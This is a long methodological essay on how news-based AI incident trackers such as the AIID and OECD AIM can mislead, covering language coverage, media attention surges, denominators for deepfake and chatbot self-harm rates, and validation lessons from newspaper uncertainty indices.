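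Translation cannot recover stories that local outlets avoid. *Spotting Information biases in Chinese and Western Media* (2017) translated Chinese news into English and found that 43% of topics overlapped with Western coverage. The study then manually checked 200 Western articles about China for which the software had found no Chinese match. Of these, 71 concerned politicians and the Communist Party, 64 the environment and 22 dissidents and artists. Another 12 did have a match that the software had missed. The study covered general news, not AI specifically, but Chinese reporting on police use of facial recognition could face similar limits.

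No published study appears to measure how many locally reported AI incidents the main trackers miss in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese. Researchers could test this by paying a few journalists in India, Egypt and Brazil to log AI incidents for a month, as Shaver and colleagues did for violence, and checking how many reached AIM.

### Different countries, different AI risks

Even in a single language, the mix of reported harms depends on the country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GDELT to find English articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. A language model identified 12,385 articles that described negative impacts and sorted the impacts into seven types of risk. An article could mention several types. The shares for the three types that differed most were:

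| Articles mentioning | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every type except privacy and security. But the tests treated each article as independent, and many newspapers can run the same syndicated story, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. The sample also leaves out Hindi newspapers in India, Zulu newspapers in South Africa and most paywalled outlets everywhere.

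Allaham and colleagues grouped the 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 36.2% of those from left-biased ones. For the category of discrimination and toxic content, the shares were 36.1% and 24.9%. Both subjects varied more among the American groups than among the six countries. The national averages imply gaps of at least 12 and 16 points between right-biased outlets and the group with the lowest share, compared with 7.5 and 10.4 points between countries. Adding a few conservative American sites to a tracker could therefore change its mix of harms as much as adding a country.

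The same label, "discrimination," also covered opposite complaints. Right-biased outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of color, while left-biased outlets reported that mortgage algorithms had rejected applicants of color. A count of "discrimination" articles would combine the two.

### When a tracker adds a language

Suppose a tracker follows AI incidents in Brazil. English outlets report 5% of them. Portuguese outlets report a further 25%, and the tracker's software recognizes 80% of those stories after translation. The tracker begins reading Portuguese in year two:

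| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Brazil | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| Records from English outlets | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Records from Portuguese outlets | none | 40 | 44 |
| Tracker's count | 10 | 50 | 55 |

The count rises fivefold in year two because the tracker improved, although nothing has changed in Brazil. The trend is misleading only in that year, and in year three the count correctly shows 10% growth.

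Zhang and colleagues' dataset may contain a jump of this kind. Their purchased Chinese articles begin in October 2023, and other sources cover different years. A monthly chart of Chinese incidents from the whole collection would probably rise that October even if incidents had not become more frequent.

A fixed panel avoids the problem by counting only reports from the same outlets throughout, as makers of national newspaper indices often do. In the example, the English outlets give 10, 10 and 11. The tracker can also link the two series, taking year two's growth from the English panel and year three's from the wider collection. That gives an index of 100, 100 and 110, which matches the true growth.

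A fixed panel of outlets gives a smaller sample. When a panel finds about ten cases a year, chance can easily change the count by four or five from one year to the next, which would hide a real increase of 10%. The panel also becomes outdated as outlets close, put up paywalls or lose readers to newer ones. Editors can still change what they cover, so an outlet that hires an AI reporter can raise the count.

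Rebuilding past data with the new sources would be better, but old articles disappear. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the 178,172 articles they wanted, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Running the old and new collections side by side while both are available is much easier. According to the ONS, GDELT did this when it changed its methods in 2015, and kept the old version going for more than a year. GDELT also publishes translated articles in separate files, so a user can keep only the English ones, but this would have excluded 59% of the articles on the days that Kwak and An studied.

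## Attention, growing use and the choice of denominator

Even when a tracker uses the same outlets every year, its incident count depends on what their editors find interesting, and their interest in AI has grown a great deal. Many more people also use AI now, which creates more chances for harm. Researchers try to correct for both changes by dividing the number of incidents by a measure such as total AI news coverage or the number of chatbot conversations. Whether AI appears to be getting safer or more dangerous often depends on which measure they use.

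### How one case brings out others

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. A problem exists for years while only specialists care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first believes society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to another issue. Downs observed that conditions are often worse before the alarm than during it, so coverage and harm can move in opposite directions. Attention also tends to stay higher afterward than it was before the alarm, which would leave a tracker's count permanently higher even if the harm had not changed.

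Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two Faces of Media Attention*, use the term "media storm" for a sudden, large and lasting increase in coverage of one subject. During a storm, outlets imitate each other and editors accept stories they would normally reject. Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995), in *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality*, found that after a spectacular event, German newspapers reported more events of the same kind, even when such events had not become more frequent.

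Most of the extra stories are minor cases, since editors would have reported the serious ones anyway. In an invented month with 40 chatbot incidents, a shocking death might change the reporting like this:

| Severity | Incidents | Reported in an ordinary month | Reported after a shocking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital stay | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Minor harm | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 22 |

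The count more than doubles, and minor cases rise from a third of the reports to more than half. Readers could notice this if a tracker published the severity mix each month.

AIM recorded what looked like a surge of related entries in early December 2026, after the US National Security Agency warned that AI discoveries threatened a widely used encryption standard. Of the 18 entries at the top of the OECD list, all dated 4 or 5 December, five concerned AI and encryption. Two reported the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, and another reported that Google and Mozilla were phasing out the standard. The software classified all five as hazards because no harm had occurred.

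Self-driving cars show how hard it is to separate a surge in press attention from a real change in incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID's series rose sharply after deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, then returned to its usual level within 6 to 12 months. They attribute the declines to the industry's response, and Uber did suspend all its autonomous driving after the 2018 death. But fading press interest would produce the same decline. In their summary table, they assert that media spikes are short-lived and do not systematically bias reporting on self-driving cars, though they also warn that the AIID overrepresents high-profile cases.

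### When a harm stops being news

Familiar harms can also drop out of the news. In the student paper *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the AIID's reports by subject. Reports of robot accidents formed a prominent group between 2015 and 2018 and then declined sharply, while coverage moved to social harms such as predictive policing and, from 2023, to generative AI. They suggest that journalists' focus had shifted. They did not compare the reports with accident records, so safer robots could also explain some of the decline.

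When a harm becomes routine, news outlets may stop covering each victim and report the total instead. This distorts the counts of a tracker that records either kind of article as one incident. On 5 December 2026 the OECD listed as one incident an attempted romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff and police had stopped before he lost any money. A day earlier it had listed AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, also as one incident.

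Suppose a country's newspapers write up 50 individual voice-cloning scams in one year. The next year the number of scams triples, but editors are tired of them and publish 20 articles about individual cases and 5 about the national total. A tracker would show a fall from 50 to 25.

AIM's total has kept rising, so any loss of interest in old harms has been smaller than the changes that raised it. That loss could still be large for a single type of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' share of coverage is increasing, some intermittent and some declining.

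A theme's share can fall without a drop in reports, because the shares of all themes must add up to 100%. If AIM held 20 privacy records out of 100 in one year and 30 out of 240 the next, after a surge in deepfake records, the privacy count would have risen by half while its share fell from 20% to 12.5%. A reader needs both the count and the share to judge whether the press is losing interest in privacy.

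### A rising count and a falling share

The same choice affects claims about AI incidents as a whole. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incident reports in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. According to the OECD website, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In January 2026 AIM's developers had described that share as stable. Perhaps it fell during the year, or perhaps the two statements describe the same small decline differently.

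Booth's growth rate also starts from an unusually low year. Chen and colleagues note that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits on data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. For example, 100 records for 2022 and 225 for 2024 would mean growth of 50% a year. If normal collection would have found 125 in 2022, growth would be 34% a year.

AIM's share uses all the events that carry an AI tag as its denominator, including product launches, investments and court rulings. Dividing by them is a good correction if newspapers start covering everything about AI more heavily, since the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. In other cases it removes real changes or creates false ones. Starting from an invented month with 30 incidents among 1,000 AI events:

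| What changes | Incidents recorded | All AI events | Share | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers cover all AI subjects twice as much | 60 | 2,000 | 3.0% | unchanged |
| AI use doubles, and so do harm and other AI news | 60 | 2,000 | 3.0% | doubled |
| An investment boom adds 1,000 business stories | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% | unchanged |
| Investors lose interest and 500 business stories disappear | 30 | 500 | 6.0% | unchanged |

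The tracker's data are identical in the first two rows, but harm has doubled in one of them. In the last row, a slump in the AI industry would lead to the headline that AI incidents had doubled as a share of the news.

The count measures how many incidents and hazards entered the record, and the share measures how much of the press's AI coverage is about harm. The share is useful for questions about journalism, such as whether coverage is becoming more negative, but neither number is a rate of harm. Dividing by every article an outlet publishes, as makers of newspaper indices often do, would at least avoid the problem in the last two rows, because AI business stories are a small part of all news.

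### Adjusting deepfake incidents for attention and tools

Abraham and colleagues tried a more ambitious correction on the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for attention and the spread of deepfake tools, the researchers dated the main break in the trend to March 2022.

Their model estimates how many incidents to expect in each month:

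expected incidents = exposure × trend over time × effect of attention

The model measures attention with Google Trends, which shows how often people around the world search for "deepfake". It measures exposure with stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star a project, much like bookmarking it. Exposure is the total stars of eight popular deepfake projects, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. By assumption, doubling this total doubles the expected number of incidents.

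The model then compares the actual number with the expected one:

excess = log(actual incidents) − log(expected incidents)

Software divides the excess series into periods with different average levels. The excess was below average until March 2022 and above it for the next 43 months.

Calling this excess "risk" is a problem because the expected number of incidents includes a smooth curve over time, which the model fits to the incidents themselves. Abraham and colleagues leave out this curve when they say that positive values mean more incidents than media hype and available tools would predict. If deepfake fraud had grown steadily along such a curve, the method would have shown no break. The break in March 2022 reflects a change in the actual counts relative to that curve.

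The early data are also very sparse. Incidents averaged about 0.2 or 0.3 a month before March 2022, or around 14 in 60 months. Most of those months had none, and zero has no logarithm, so the method needs a substitute value for them. That value strongly affects the low level before the break. It may also affect the study's finding that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. The study compared the three months before the policy with the three months after, and at those rates each period would have contained about one incident or none.

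The timing of the break depends on the settings:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high-risk period |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2023 |
| Main model (24-month half-life) | March 2022 |
| Same model, divided into five periods instead of three | January 2023 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| 24-month half-life in the test of half-lives | September 2021 |

The last row should match the main model, because Abraham and colleagues describe the same half-life and the same penalty for adding breaks, but it differs by six months. Deepfake incidents move from a low level to a higher one in all these versions, as they do in the raw counts, but the claim that the adjustment revealed the change a year early does not hold across them.

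The proposed cause does not fit either. Abraham and colleagues say the March 2022 break coincided with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. The code history of *roop* (2023) begins on 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break and later than every adjusted date in the table, so Roop cannot have caused the rise.

The evidence for the attention adjustment is also weak. A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, was associated with 88% more incidents, but the standard error is so large that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. The direction of cause is also unclear. When deepfake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, global searches for the term jumped about tenfold. If harmful deepfakes cause the searches, adjusting for searches removes part of the harm the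 study is meant to measure.

Stars have a similar weakness because people may star a project after reading about it in the news. Star counts also miss fraud committed with commercial services. These weaknesses matter in the five-period version. From February to September 2025, the AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest in the series and about twice the average of the two previous years. But the adjusted risk fell back to almost exactly its historical average because the star total had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per unit of use or the star total had simply grown faster than the incident count.

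Researchers could test the attention adjustment on self-driving cars, where California's collision reports provide a better record. If adjusting the AI Incident Database's crash series for Google searches brought it closer to the official series, there would be some reason to trust the method on deepfakes.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Records of self-harm involving chatbots multiplied in both trackers between 2024 and 2025, partly because of duplicates and composite stories. To find out whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous or just more widely used, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately from other sources. They defined exposure as conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm, and harm as those in which the chatbot encouraged such acts or failed to discourage them.

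| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harm (undesired responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | falls to 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which is upside down. With rounded growth figures, 1.7/3 is 0.57.)

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half, and both results rest on these assumptions:

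- Chatbot use grew in a straight line between the few dates with published user numbers.
- About 18% of users were in the US, and shares of web traffic show how large other companies' chatbots were compared with ChatGPT.
- In every week of both years, 0.15% of users had a conversation showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published this figure for its own users in October 2025.
- ChatGPT's responses were undesired 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Other chatbots did equally well.
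- Users stayed with the default model.

The number of users, the US share and the 0.15% appear in both harm and exposure, so they cancel when harm is divided by exposure, leaving only the undesired share. Mengesha and colleagues took that share from OpenAI's published tests of its own models. The fall in harm per conversation is therefore an input to the estimate, which used no incident reports or records of actual harm.

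Changing the assumptions shows which results depend on them:

| Variation | Growth in harm | Harm per conversation, 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 1.7 times | 0.56 |
| Only half as many users raised suicide in 2024 (0.075%) | 3.3 times | 0.56 |
| Other chatbots, with 35% of use in 2025, did not improve | 2.1 times | 0.71 |

The second row is plausible because a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that the share of US adults using chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the share who raised suicide with a chatbot may have grown too. The third row matters because OpenAI's share of use was falling, from around 80% to around 60%, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini as of May 2026.

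The 60% figure probably overstates the level of harm, since OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations. An average can also hide the worst cases. Many of the reported deaths followed thousands of messages, and models can become less reliable over long conversations. Better answers in short exchanges would lower the average even if long exchanges stayed just as dangerous.

The incident records provide a rough check. Individual cases tripled in both trackers, but exposure also tripled, so reported cases per conversation did not change. With only a handful of cases, chance and press attention could easily hide a fall of almost half in this rate, but the trackers do not show one.

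To account for uncertainty, the team assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated the result. Chatbot use rose while harm per use fell in 58.6% of simulations, and both rose in 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% were too close to call. The most likely reading is that chatbots became safer per conversation.

### Which denominator to use

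People often disagree about these numbers because they are trying to answer different questions. A parent deciding whether a child can use a chatbot needs to know the rate of harm per conversation, while a crisis service planning its staff needs to know the total number of cases, since a lower rate is little help if more people call.

Even for a single purpose, there may be several measures of use, and they grow at different speeds. During 2025 ChatGPT's weekly users rose 2.8 times, from 300 million to about 850 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes how insurers could cover AI agents, reports that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled. If incidents had risen by half that year, incidents per user would have fallen to 53% of their earlier level, and incidents per dollar to less than 38%. The report also divides an index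 of incidents by an index of usage, and repeats the calculation with one or two of the inputs left out. The deepfake study could likewise leave out some of its eight GitHub projects to check whether one popular project accounts for the result.

It is even harder to find a good denominator for deliberate harms. Chatbot use is a reasonable measure of the opportunity to give bad advice, but nobody records how often criminals attempt fraud, and failed attempts rarely reach the police. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classified deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks as "unclassifiable". They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by dividing by the population that criminals might target, which they call a weak denominator. Three of them also worked on the deepfake study, which used GitHub stars to reach a much firmer conclusion about a closely related harm. The decision not to classify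 seems better supported than that conclusion.

### When a tracker makes the news

Trackers can also add to the attention that affects their counts. On 2 February 2026, Atherton published a roundup of the 108 incident IDs that the AIID had added since the beginning of November. In one heading, Atherton wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". This was an editor's interpretation of a batch of records, some of which covered events from earlier years. The post gave no rate of fraud and no comparison with the number of earlier cases.

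Four days later the *Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud was happening "on an industrial scale", citing a study. Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning about how much weight an informal post can gain. Other outlets followed, including TechCentral.ie, whose *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also called the post a study.

In *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, Nawrocki (2026) wrote on a payments trade site that the AIID had documented more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents in those three months. But the 108 records covered every kind of AI incident, including a robotaxi that ran over a cat and a false earthquake alert. Only 38 of the titles use the word "deepfake". Adding other fake images, videos and voices brings the number to roughly 60.

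Articles like these can themselves become records. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an AIM entry about a reported growth of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes, and AIM counts it as an incident. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is another such entry, from April. In July AIM added a second entry with the same title, which gives national fraud totals for the US and the UK. In the same way, a newspaper article about the AIID's count of deepfake fraud could enter AIM as another incident of deepfake fraud.

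The direct effect is probably small, since AIM adds more than 20 records a day and stories about trackers are uncommon. The indirect effect could be larger. After an article about industrial-scale fraud, a local editor may assign a reporter to find a victim, and readers may submit old cases to the AIID. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A tracker could start by marking every record whose articles cite an incident database and publishing its count with and without those records. The AIID could also compare the number of deepfake submissions it received in the weeks before and after the *Guardian* article appeared on 6 February 2026.

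## Newspaper uncertainty indices: validation without a true record

Researchers can check news records of robotaxi crashes against California's official list of collisions. There is no official record of uncertainty about economic policy, so economists have spent a decade testing their newspaper-based Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index by other means. Most AI harms have no official list either, so the makers of AI trackers could use many of the same tests.

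### How the index works

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten leading American newspapers from January 1985 onward. They counted articles with at least one word from each of three groups:

- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

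Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. Five steps turn the monthly counts into an index:

1. Divide each paper's count by the number of articles of every kind that it published that month.
2. Divide the resulting series by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) over 1985 to 2009, so that every paper's series varies equally.
3. Average the papers for each month.
4. Find the mean of those averages over 1985 to 2009.
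5. Multiply each month's average by 100 and divide it by that mean, which sets the long-run level to 100.

Here are the steps for two invented papers, with the three months serving as the whole baseline period:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Courier*: matching articles / all articles | 10 / 1,000 | 20 / 1,000 | 60 / 2,000 |
| *Courier*: share | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| *Courier*: share ÷ standard deviation (1 point) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
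| *Ledger*: matching articles / all articles | 20 / 500 | 10 / 500 | 30 / 500 |
| *Ledger*: share | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| *Ledger*: share ÷ standard deviation (2 points) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of the two papers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Index (average ÷ 2 × 100) | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The number of matching articles triples between February and March, from 30 to 90, but the index only doubles, because the *Courier* published twice as many articles in total in March. Step 2 keeps the *Ledger*, whose share swings more widely, from dominating the average. An index of 150 means coverage was 1.5 times its usual level, but uncertainty itself may have risen by more or less than that.

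### The 12,000-article audit

Baker and colleagues spent six months designing an audit and another 18 months running it. Teams of University of Chicago students read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 and decided whether each one discussed economic policy uncertainty. They had a 65-page guide, at least 100 practice articles each, and weekly meetings about hard cases. They read the articles in random order so that a student who grew stricter with practice would not create a false trend.

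Baker and colleagues chose the policy words by testing about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidates against the students' answers and keeping the combination that produced the fewest errors. That combination excludes "tax" because the word brought in articles about things like taxable securities.

They then compared an index based on the students' answers with one based on the keywords. The two indices had a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data for 1985–2012 and 0.93 in yearly data for 1900–2010. The gap between them had almost no correlation with economic growth (−0.02). That matters because errors that grew in recessions would create a false link between uncertainty and recessions.

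The 0.86 correlation partly reflects a factor that the two indices share. Each index multiplies a share of the audited articles by the proportion of all articles that contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word. That proportion was 2.3 times as high in the crisis of 2008–09 as in the calm years from 2003 to mid-2007. The fraction of those articles that also had a policy word varied much less, from 0.36 to 0.51 across the eight periods that Baker and colleagues list. With a common factor that varies this much, the two indices would move together even if the policy words were mediocre at picking out the relevant articles.

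The audit also could not detect uncertainty in articles that used phrases like "it remains unclear" but no form of "uncertain." To save time, the students read only the 0.5% of articles that contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word.

### Checks that need no readers

Newspapers might exaggerate uncertainty when the party they oppose holds the presidency. Baker and colleagues split their ten newspapers into the five most Republican and the five most Democratic, based on whether each preferred terms like "death tax" or "estate tax". The indices from the two groups had a correlation of 0.92. This makes partisan distortion unlikely, but it cannot rule out a bias that both groups share, such as a fashion for writing about uncertainty.

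"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" also compares its newspaper index with the VIX, a measure of expected stock market swings derived from option prices. The correlation was 0.58. Replacing the policy words with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market" raised it to 0.73. In effect, this tested the method on a subject that has an independent measure, since policy uncertainty has none.

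The US government shutdowns of 1995–96 provided a different kind of check on the index. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about them, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index did not spike. Heavy political coverage alone is therefore not enough to raise it.

"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" also cites commercial use as validation, since Bloomberg and Reuters distribute its index to banks and hedge funds. This is weak evidence, because customers can find a number useful without knowing whether it is accurate.

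### When readers disagree

*Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the audit. Only 16% of the articles had more than one reader. Pairs of readers agreed 80% of the time, or 0.60 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

To find out whether the disagreements were mistakes or came from ambiguous writing, Keith and colleagues had ten analysts and PhD students recode 37 of the articles. The new answers matched the original ones 70% of the time where the original readers had agreed, and 50% of the time where they had split. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that some articles are inherently ambiguous.

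The 50% is close to inevitable, however. If one original reader answered yes and the other no, any new answer matches exactly half of them. The new readers' agreement with each other is more informative. They agreed about equally often on both groups, 68% and 65% of the time, so ambiguity was not confined to the articles that had split the original readers. The examples Keith and colleagues describe are more convincing than the percentages. One article mentioned an economic downturn and a change of administration without connecting them, so readers had to decide whether the two were linked. The audit guide had 17 pages of "hard calls".

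Keith and colleagues also tested how much the index depends on the method. They trained a simple classifier on 1,844 audited articles and applied it to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. On later audited articles, the classifier performed slightly better than the keywords, with an F1 of 0.71 against 0.64. But its index correlated at only 0.38 with a keyword index built from the same newspaper. They call this concerning for the validity of the original index.

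The classifier may be a larger source of error than the keywords. All its training articles contained economy and uncertainty words, and over 40% of the audited articles were positive. Applied to the whole newspaper, it estimated that around 20% or 40% of articles were about economic policy uncertainty, depending on how the team combined its outputs. Neither estimate is plausible, because only about one article in 200 contains both kinds of word.

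It is also unclear which index correlates better with the VIX, a measure of expected stock market volatility. The classifier's correlation was 0.26. Keith and colleagues report the keyword index's correlation as 0.15 in the text and 0.37 in a table, so the classifier's is higher only if the first figure is right. An earlier study they cite, which sorted articles by topic, reached a correlation of 0.94 with the original index. Different methods can therefore agree closely, but a low correlation is not enough to determine which measure is wrong.

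### Language models in place of keywords

Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained more capable language models on 10,393 articles from the same audit. The keywords found 45% of the articles the students marked as positive, and the best language model found 82%. The language models were also more accurate on articles the students felt certain about. The main one was wrong on 18% of those articles and 37% of the ones the students felt unsure about, whereas the keywords were wrong on about 40% of both.

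To compare the indices, Hartley trained the models on articles up to 2005 and tested them on 2006 to 2012. The monthly correlations with the students' index were:

| Method | Counting yes-or-no answers | Adding up probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Longformer, a compact model for long texts | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Hartley's 0.24 and the 0.86 from Baker and colleagues measure the same keywords. Part of the gap comes from sample size. Hartley's test had 818 articles over 84 months, about ten a month, so one wrong article could move a month's value by ten percentage points. Hartley also seems to have compared the audited articles directly, without the common factor that raised the earlier figure. Sample size cannot explain the whole gap, because the language models did much better on the same articles.

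A good score on audited articles does not guarantee a good score on ordinary ones. Hartley applied the main model to about 360 million old newspaper articles, many with scanning errors, and it flagged between 1% and 3% of them. The keyword search flagged 0.003%. Scanning errors certainly hurt keyword searches, but the audit contained no sports reports or crime stories, so it cannot show how many of the extra articles were flagged correctly. Iacoviello and Tong's *The AI-GPR Index* (2026) has since used GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind AIM, to score about five million articles for geopolitical risk.

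In an earlier version of the paper, Hartley machine-translated the test articles into 29 languages. The model's probabilities shifted substantially from one language to the next, and Hartley had to choose a new cutoff for each. With those cutoffs, the model beat the English keywords in every language. An AI tracker that uses one set of instructions for all languages may therefore be stricter in Korean than in Portuguese, and its developers should check for such differences.

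### Prediction as a test

If an index measures something real, it should help predict other things that depend on what it measures. Baker and colleagues tested this by comparing companies that depend heavily on government with companies that depend on it much less. Makers of guided missiles, for example, get 78% of their revenue from federal purchases. When the index rose, the share prices of the more dependent companies became more volatile, and their investment and hiring fell relative to other companies. This held after the researchers controlled for the VIX.

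Baker, Bloom and Davis estimated a model in which each economic series depends on the past values of all the others. A jump in their policy uncertainty index as large as its rise between 2005–06 and 2011–12 foreshadowed a fall of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. They do not claim to have proved that uncertainty caused these falls, since governments also change policy in response to the economy.

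An index can match human readers better yet predict stock returns worse. Hartley repeated an earlier study of stock returns using data from 1900 to 1950. In months when the original keyword index rose by 10%, returns were about 0.3 percentage points lower. This link disappeared with the language models' indices, which match human readers better. It came back under the two looser cutoffs when Hartley kept only articles with a negative tone. The keywords had apparently picked out alarming news, while the language models also included routine policy reports. The comparison is imperfect because the keyword and language-model indices used different newspaper archives.

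Researchers can disagree as much about how to score a forecast as about how to make one. In 2020, the political scientists Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis used ICEWS event records to forecast outbreaks of civil war. They reported that a model based on theories of escalation did better than a baseline built on countries' slow-changing characteristics, and better than several other event-data models. A year later, Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward found that this ranking depended on a smoothing step in the accuracy score. Without it, several of the other event-data models did better. Blair and Sambanis defended their work in a published reply.

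### Uncertainty or talk about uncertainty

Keith and colleagues distinguish actual uncertainty from perceived uncertainty. If managers delay hiring because the news alarms them, perceived uncertainty is what affects the economy, and a measure of alarming news may be the right one. This defense of newspaper indices would not work for an AI incident tracker, because a patient who takes a double dose on a chatbot's advice is harmed whether or not anyone reads about it.

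The two kinds of uncertainty can diverge. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2025), an overview from the International Monetary Fund, compares measures from text, financial markets and surveys. In 2025 the American EPU index reached a record high, while market measures were elevated but not extreme and survey measures barely rose. The overview concludes that uncertainty was above its long-term level but below its peaks in the global financial crisis and the pandemic. The newspaper index alone would have suggested that 2025 was more uncertain than either crisis.

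Journalists also report rising uncertainty much more often than falling uncertainty. In the Chicago audit, only 5% of the relevant articles were mainly about a decline in uncertainty. AI trackers face the same imbalance, since a harm that stops happening rarely makes the news.

### Two newspaper measures of AI

At least two economists have built newspaper series about AI. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, adapted the EPU method to create an AI Uncertainty Index. He started with 34,187 articles that the news archive Factiva had tagged as being about AI, kept those from 20 American and European outlets, and counted the ones that contained a word from each of three groups: AI, the economy and uncertainty. The AI group includes company names such as "amazon" and "apple", the economy group includes "growth" and "job", and the uncertainty group includes "risk", so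 the index would count an article explaining that Amazon's AI poses little risk to jobs.

Reyes checked the index in three ways:

- **Reading articles.** He reviewed 120 random articles to confirm that his software had separated them correctly and recorded details such as the date. This tested the extraction of the text, and does not show how many of the counted articles expressed uncertainty about AI.
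- **Matching peaks to events.** He read the articles behind the largest peaks and linked them to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a US executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. AI has had so many major events since 2022 that almost any peak would have one nearby. Hartley, who did the same for the nineteenth century, calls such matching "inherently ad hoc".
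- **Comparing indices.** The correlations with the EPU index, the VIX and two other measures of uncertainty were between −0.2 and 0.2.

Reyes interprets the low correlations as evidence that his index captures something new. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that a high correlation with the VIX showed their index was working. Both arguments can be right, but an index of pure noise would also correlate weakly with everything. Having people read a random sample of the counted articles would help settle the question.

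The index divides by all the articles an outlet publishes, so it rises when AI gets more coverage of any kind. In *Uncertainty*, a shorter account of the work, Reyes (2026) corrects for this by removing the part of the index that moves with general news about AI and the economy, and using the remainder only in months with a recorded AI event. A jump in the uncorrected index preceded higher share prices, but after the correction share prices fell by about 0.3%, wages by 0.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%. Even the direction of the effect on share prices therefore depends on how one separates uncertainty from excitement. The Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a British research center, publishes the series, and its *AI Uncertainty Index* page accurately describes it as tracking "discussion of uncertainty".

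Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained at least one AI term and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "threat" or "fear". The share of the newspaper's articles that met this test rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Much of this rise could come from growth in AI coverage alone, because long business articles often contain a word like "threat".

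Software sorted the 7,787 articles into 18 topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each, with a language model as a second reviewer, and kept a topic if at least five of the 20 discussed an actual or potential harm from AI. A topic could therefore be kept even if 15 of those articles discussed no such harm. Because Shen chose typical articles instead of random ones, the review cannot show what share of all 7,787 were about AI risk.

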